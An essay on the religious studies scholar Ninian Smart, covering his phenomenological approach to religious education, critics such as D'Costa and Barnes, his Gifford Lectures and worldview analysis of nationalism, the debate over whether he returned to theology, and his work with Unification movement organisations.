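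*Working Paper 36*, the secondary project's main statement, published in 1971, distinguished three ways of teaching religion. A "confessional" teacher aims to bring pupils into a faith, and an "anti-dogmatic" teacher presents religion as a set of bare facts. The project recommended the third, a "phenomenological" or "undogmatic" approach, in which the teacher uses scholarship and empathy to help pupils understand religions without promoting any of them. Teachers could plan lessons around Smart's dimensions of religion, for instance by comparing a Jewish Passover meal with a Christian communion service as rituals and asking what story each recalls. Educators in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and southern Africa also adopted the model.

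Smart answered the "abolitionists", as The Irish Times calls them, by arguing that religious education could meet the same academic standards as history or geography. This was a sensible strategy in a country where fewer parents went to church and more belonged to other religions. The approach was also demanding for teachers, many of whom had trained only in Christianity.

### Three objections

According to Reisz, Gavin D'Costa, a Catholic theologian at the University of Bristol, complained that the method Smart and others had proposed "should not and could not involve faith as its starting point". In D'Costa's view, theologians had traditionally read scripture within the church and with the help of the Holy Spirit, and those who gave this up to suit the modern university were no longer doing theology properly. He argued in *Why I... believe universities need theology and theology needs faith*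 that the older kind of theology would also benefit universities, because it suggests reasons for having universities other than their usefulness.

Green called the charge "ridiculous". He had sat in Smart's seminars beside believers from most of the world's religions, some of them fundamentalists, and as an Irish Anglican from Belfast he thought the experience had prepared him for life.

Green shows that Smart welcomed religious students, but this does not answer D'Costa's complaint. A fundamentalist could speak freely in a Lancaster seminar and still be unable to settle a point by appeal to revelation. Smart would have agreed, because he distinguished work that sets out the truth of one tradition from the scientific study of religion, though he thought the two overlapped. He did not regard theology as worthless, and according to Wiebe, he maintained even in his Lancaster inaugural that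 being religious was more important than studying religion. He and D'Costa disagree about whether a public university should let one faith supply the premises. Smart's rule seems fairer for a department that teaches people of many faiths, but D'Costa is right that it disadvantages theologians.

L. Philip Barnes, a specialist in religious education, criticised the phenomenological approach in schools. Barnes and Kay (2000), in *Developments in Religious Education in England and Wales (Part 2)*, trace its rise in the late 1960s and early 1970s chiefly to Smart's influence. Barnes argued in a series of articles that its supporters treated religious experience as basic and doctrine as a secondary expression of it. Pupils could easily conclude that all religions express the same experience in different words, and that their disagreements matter little. But Muslims and Christians disagree about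 whether Jesus was divine, and both think the answer matters. Barnes also doubted that children could set aside their own beliefs and enter into someone else's.

In *Learning from religions as ‘skilful means’*, Teece replies that Smart's original intentions were well suited to a critical religious education. The 1968 book supports Teece, since Smart wanted pupils to discuss whether religious claims were true. Barnes's point about truth therefore applies better to teachers who adopted only the descriptive half of Smart's programme. His point about experience is closer to what Smart argued in *Reasons and Faiths*, although that book used types of experience to explain why doctrines differ.

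In *Religion Clichés* (2015), Tenzan Eaghll criticized a 1972 article in which Smart had tried to debunk clichés about comparative religion. Eaghll updated the list with examples such as "religion is the sacred" and "religion is about peace". He argued that scholars who attribute such an essence to religion obscure the politics of religious education, including the assumptions behind the subject itself.

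Smart had a partial defence, since he distrusted the search for essences in earlier phenomenology, and a list of dimensions does not require religions to share one. But somebody must still decide what counts as a religion before describing it, and the original six dimensions had no heading for political power. A story that Morgan tells with approval shows why that omission matters. When an audience in Northern Ireland asked Smart what use Buddhism was to them, he answered that it would teach them about *ahimsa*, or non-violence. Buddhists do teach non-violence, but in Sri Lanka, where Smart had first met Buddhism, prominent monks later supported the government's war against Tamil separatists. A class that learned only about *ahimsa* would have been poorly prepared to understand them.

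## Did Smart return to theology in his later career?

In 1976 Smart took a half-time professorship at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and from then on split each year between Santa Barbara and Lancaster. Over the next fifteen years he published two books that recommended a religious outlook, one of them with "Christian Systematic Theology" in its title. Wiebe, his former student, concluded that Smart had gone back to theology.

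### Lancaster and Santa Barbara

Smart gave up his Lancaster chair in 1982, stayed on as an honorary professor, and became emeritus in 1989, when he went full-time at Santa Barbara. He retired from Santa Barbara in 1998. Sources therefore differ on when he retired from Lancaster. The University of California's *In Memoriam Roderick Ninian Smart* and the Los Angeles Times give 1982, but Wiebe has him working only half-time in California until 1989.

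Smart was a professor at Santa Barbara from 1976, but he probably became the J. F. Rowny Professor in the Comparative Study of Religions only in 1988. The Gifford Archives biography says that he became the first Rowny Professor in 1976. The University of California's memorial, by his colleague Richard Hecht, gives no date for the title and mentions it separately from his arrival.

Smart chaired the department for a time. Hecht remembered him cycling to campus so slowly that pedestrians overtook him, and telling first-year students that religious studies was time travel. In the 1990s, he and Phillip Hammond published several books on California's religions, which they saw as the world's religions in miniature.

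Smart probably reached his largest audience through television. He was editorial consultant to *The Long Search* (1977), a thirteen-part BBC series in which the theatre director Ronald Eyre travelled to meet followers of different religions. Smart also wrote a book to go with it. The format suited him, since Eyre let believers explain themselves and did not judge whether they were right.

### The Gifford Lectures

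Adam Gifford, a Scottish judge who died in 1887, left money to Scotland's four universities for public lectures on natural theology. His will allowed lecturers of any denomination or none, but asked them not to rely on revelation. Smart had called for a new natural theology at Birmingham in 1961. He gave the Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh in the winter of 1979–80 and published them as *Beyond Ideology* (1981). In the introduction he explained that he had first called the book *The Varieties of Religious Identity*, after William James's *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, the most famous book in the series.

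Smart began with the contact between cultures that jets, trade and television had brought about. He called the result a "global city" rather than the more familiar "global village" because cities have separate quarters, great inequality and riots. A Polish Marxist now had to reckon with Catholicism, and a Muslim with Marx, so people needed a way to compare outlooks, including secular ones.

He then compared Christianity with Buddhism. Christians think of history as running in one direction and share in Christ through rituals such as communion. Theravada Buddhists think of time as cyclical and use meditation to see that they have no permanent self. According to the Gifford Lectures summary, the Christian accepts the need for a secure identity and finds it in Christ, while the Buddhist tries to dissolve the need. Smart thought the two religions were complementary because both look at ordinary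 life from the standpoint of something beyond it, which he called "the Beyond".

He also thought that both were compatible with science. In the last chapter, *Secular Ideology Religion and Science*, he argued that God is not an extra force at work in the universe, so belief in God does not compete with physics. Many Christians would find this hard to accept, since they pray in the hope that God will do something.

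Smart next turned to secular outlooks. Nationalism and Marxism had given people identity and purpose but had often reduced individual freedom. He devoted a chapter to China, where he thought Confucianism and Buddhism had been too weak to rebuild the country after foreign powers humiliated it. Mao's Marxism could, and Smart believed that by the 1930s there was no real alternative, though he condemned the regime's dogmatism and its treatment of Tibet.

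Liberal democracies treated individuals better, but Smart thought they relied on a shallow kind of utilitarianism. An unemployed young man in a welfare state does not starve, but he has spent his childhood preparing for a job that nobody will give him, so he concludes that society does not need him. A government that counts only his income will miss this. Smart suggested that public policy should aim at reducing indignities, and half-seriously named the view "dignitarianism". He had used traditional utilitarianism in the 1958 note as the better alternative to the negative kind, but now he complained that utilitarians had not thought hard enough about what happiness is.

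Finally, Smart asked why individuals deserve such respect. He accepted that one could take human rights as a first principle, but he wanted a stronger basis for opposing nationalism and Marxism. He doubted that anyone could derive the sanctity of persons from facts about the natural world. He also didn't want to argue that free societies produce better science and art, because somebody might find a despotism that produced more. He proposed instead that people are sacred because of their relationship to God. He called the resulting outlook "transcendental pluralism". It combined respect for the individual with rights for minorities, federal government where peoples share a territory, and openness to both Christian and Buddhist insight.

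Smart was wise to call this a commitment rather than a proof, because it is the weakest part of the book. A sceptic who asks why human beings are sacred can also ask why a relationship to God would make them so. The partnership between the two religions is uneven here as well. Smart admitted that the Buddhist teaching of no-self does not by itself explain the sanctity of the person, so Christianity has to support human rights while Buddhism mainly contributes humility and compassion.

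### Worldview analysis and the nation

Smart used the term "worldview analysis" for the study of religions and secular outlooks by the same methods. Hecht recalled that Smart coined it partly to answer passengers beside him on long flights who asked what he did. Smart also had a more serious reason, since he argued in *The World's Religions and Ideologies in Interaction* that if Maoism has many of the formal properties of Confucianism or Buddhism, scholars should compare them, whatever the word "religion" normally covers.

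Nationalism was his favourite case. In *The nature of a religion and the nature of secular worldviews*, from his 1989 book *The World's Religions*, he described it using the same seven dimensions he used for religions. Citizens salute a flag, sing an anthem and visit the Lincoln Memorial much as pilgrims visit a shrine. Italian schoolchildren learn a national story that includes Caesar, Dante and Garibaldi. The nation has an ethic of loyalty, taxpaying and military service, and people feel pride and grief on its behalf. It also has institutions, monuments and a sacred territory. Doctrine was the only dimension he had trouble applying, because beyond the claim that each people should govern itself, nationalists have to borrow their ideas from liberalism, Marxism or an ancestral religion.

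Smart went further in *Secular Ideologies*, a chapter of *Beyond Ideology*. The French historian Ernest Renan had called the nation a daily plebiscite, meaning that it depends on the continuing consent of its people. Smart preferred "daily sacrament". He was thinking of what Oxford philosophers called performative acts, which bring something about, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. In his example, some friends on their way to a film meet John and invite him along. John becomes one of "us" by accepting, whereas just standing nearby would not have been enough. Smart thought that people make themselves a nation through thousands of such acts, including speaking the language, cheering at a football match and remembering the war dead.

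The comparison helps to explain behaviour that would be puzzling if a nation were only a convenient way to organise roads and schools. People feel that an invasion is sacrilege even when the land is of little use to them. They also accept a demand from the state that they would refuse from almost anybody else. Smart observed that an Albanian clan could oblige its members to kill, whereas most modern people regard a clan killing as murder and a killing in war as a duty. He inferred that the nation had become the "ultimate" group. He could also explain why many newly independent African countries were fragile. Colonial boundaries had given them a state before their peoples had a common history to celebrate.

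But a state can jail people who refuse to pay taxes or join the army, so obedience is poor evidence of devotion. Renan's plebiscite also accounts for consent, which Smart's sacrament does not. A Kurd in Turkey may speak Turkish and attend the parades without consenting to belong. And a Pole can be a Catholic and a patriot without any sense of contradiction, though she could hardly be a Catholic and a Muslim. Smart allowed for this by describing national ideologies as "double decker", with patriotism on one level and a way of life such as social democracy or Marxism on the other. That description is sensible, but it makes nationalism part of a worldview, and Smart conceded that it was not a complete one.

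Marxism had the doctrines that nationalism lacked, along with festivals, heroes and a story of how history would end. But Smart wrote in 1989 that it looked hollow in much of Eastern Europe, where people went through the rituals unmoved. Most of the region's communist governments fell that year. He had less success with scientific humanism, the outlook of people who rely on science and reject religion. He could suggest only "perhaps the skyscraper and the stadium" as its material symbols.

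Smart did not call any of these outlooks religions. Marxists and humanists usually think of themselves as opposed to religion, and he thought a scholar should respect that. He also rejected the theologian Paul Tillich's term "quasi-religions", because it suggested that these outlooks were failed attempts at religion.

### Wiebe's criticism and Smart's reply

In the first chapter of *Beyond Ideology*, Smart distinguished describing worldviews from judging them. Wiebe's objection concerns the judging. His best evidence comes from the Times Higher Education Supplement, where Smart wrote in 1982 that forming a worldview from the religious, political and cultural elements of the West was "a sort of theology", and that he had attempted it in the Gifford Lectures.

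Wiebe's other main piece of evidence is *Christian systematic theology in a world context* (1991), which Smart wrote with another former student, Steven Konstantine. They described themselves as modern, liberal and scientifically minded, and offered a Christian vision that was "easy to share but impossible to prove". They thought a reflective person could still hold it with inner certitude.

Wiebe thought that moving to America had encouraged the change, though not caused it. Smart admired the American Academy of Religion, the main professional society for the subject in the United States, and was its president in 2000. Theologians made up much of its membership, but he objected only to members who wanted to reduce the subject to the theology of one tradition. He hoped to found a World Academy of Religion on the same model, to complement the International Association for the History of Religions,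 which he considered more "purist".

Smart used the word "purists" for scholars who wanted religious studies to consist only of scientific research, and Wiebe was one of them. Wiebe had gone to Lancaster hoping to use philosophy to defend religion, but the strongest influence on him there was Smart's investigation of whether a science of religion could be free of theology. He came to think that faith had compromised the whole field, according to *The Faith of the Scholars*, a Religion Online review of his work. Wiebe (2005) still objected to the pressure on scholars of religion to show that they were socially relevant. He wrote about Smart with affection, but he had taken a side in the argument he was describing.

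Smart replied that religious studies had always had room for more than description. He and Konstantine argued that anyone who starts to think about the facts of religion will also ask which worldviews are true or good. They called the attempt to answer that question "religious reflection", which meant using what scholars know about religions to judge worldviews or build a new one. They avoided calling this simply "theology", and Smart hoped the broader term would keep any one church from taking over the subject.

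This is a reasonable defence. Politics departments employ people who study how voters behave and others who ask what justice is, and few people think the second group discredits the first. Smart's difficulty was that he did both jobs himself, sometimes on the same page. Near the end of *Beyond Ideology* he classed Islam with Marxism as a "theocratic" ideology that had trouble with pluralism, and said that Hinduism, Buddhism and the modern West were more favourable to it. He presented this as a description, but his recommendation depended on it. A historian might have countered with the Christians and Jews who kept their own courts under the Ottoman sultans, or the Buddhist nationalists of Sri Lanka. Smart acknowledged elsewhere in the book that modern Buddhists had not resisted nationalism very well.

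The 1991 book is plainly theology, and *Beyond Ideology* comes close. "Return" is a less accurate word, because Smart had never given up theological questions. Even in 1968 he had wanted schoolchildren to discuss whether religious claims were true. He also kept producing descriptive work, such as *Dimensions of the Sacred*. *The holy city of Washington DC* (1996), a review of that book for Times Higher Education, found "neither polemic nor apology" in it and said the author's religion would have been hard to guess had he not stated it. *Withered by the Sun*, a review in First Things, a magazine sympathetic to traditional theology, praised the same book but called it a beautiful bloom on the dying plant of religious studies. The reviewer evidently did not think Smart had returned to theology.

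### Dialogue and the Unification movement

Smart hoped that understanding between religions would help to keep the peace, and he worked to promote it outside universities as well. Much of this work was with organisations sponsored by Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification movement, whose followers regard him as a messiah. Smart took part in Moon's Assemblies of the World's Religions between 1985 and 1992 and wrote the foreword to *World Scripture* (1991), a Unification anthology of sacred texts. When he died, he was president of the Inter Religious Federation for World Peace, which Moon also founded.

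Former members and parents accused the movement of manipulating recruits, and an American court convicted Moon of tax offences in 1982. Critics such as the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz had objected since the 1970s that academics who accepted Moon's support were lending him respectability. Their complaint was about scholars in general. Neither the University of California's memorial nor the Los Angeles Times obituary mentions Smart's part in the movement's work.

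Smart's agnostic method gave him a good reason to study Unification as seriously as older religions. In *The World's Religions*, he listed it among the newer and "more problematic" forms of Christianity. Presiding over one of Moon's organisations went well beyond study and would have made it awkward for him to write critically about the movement.
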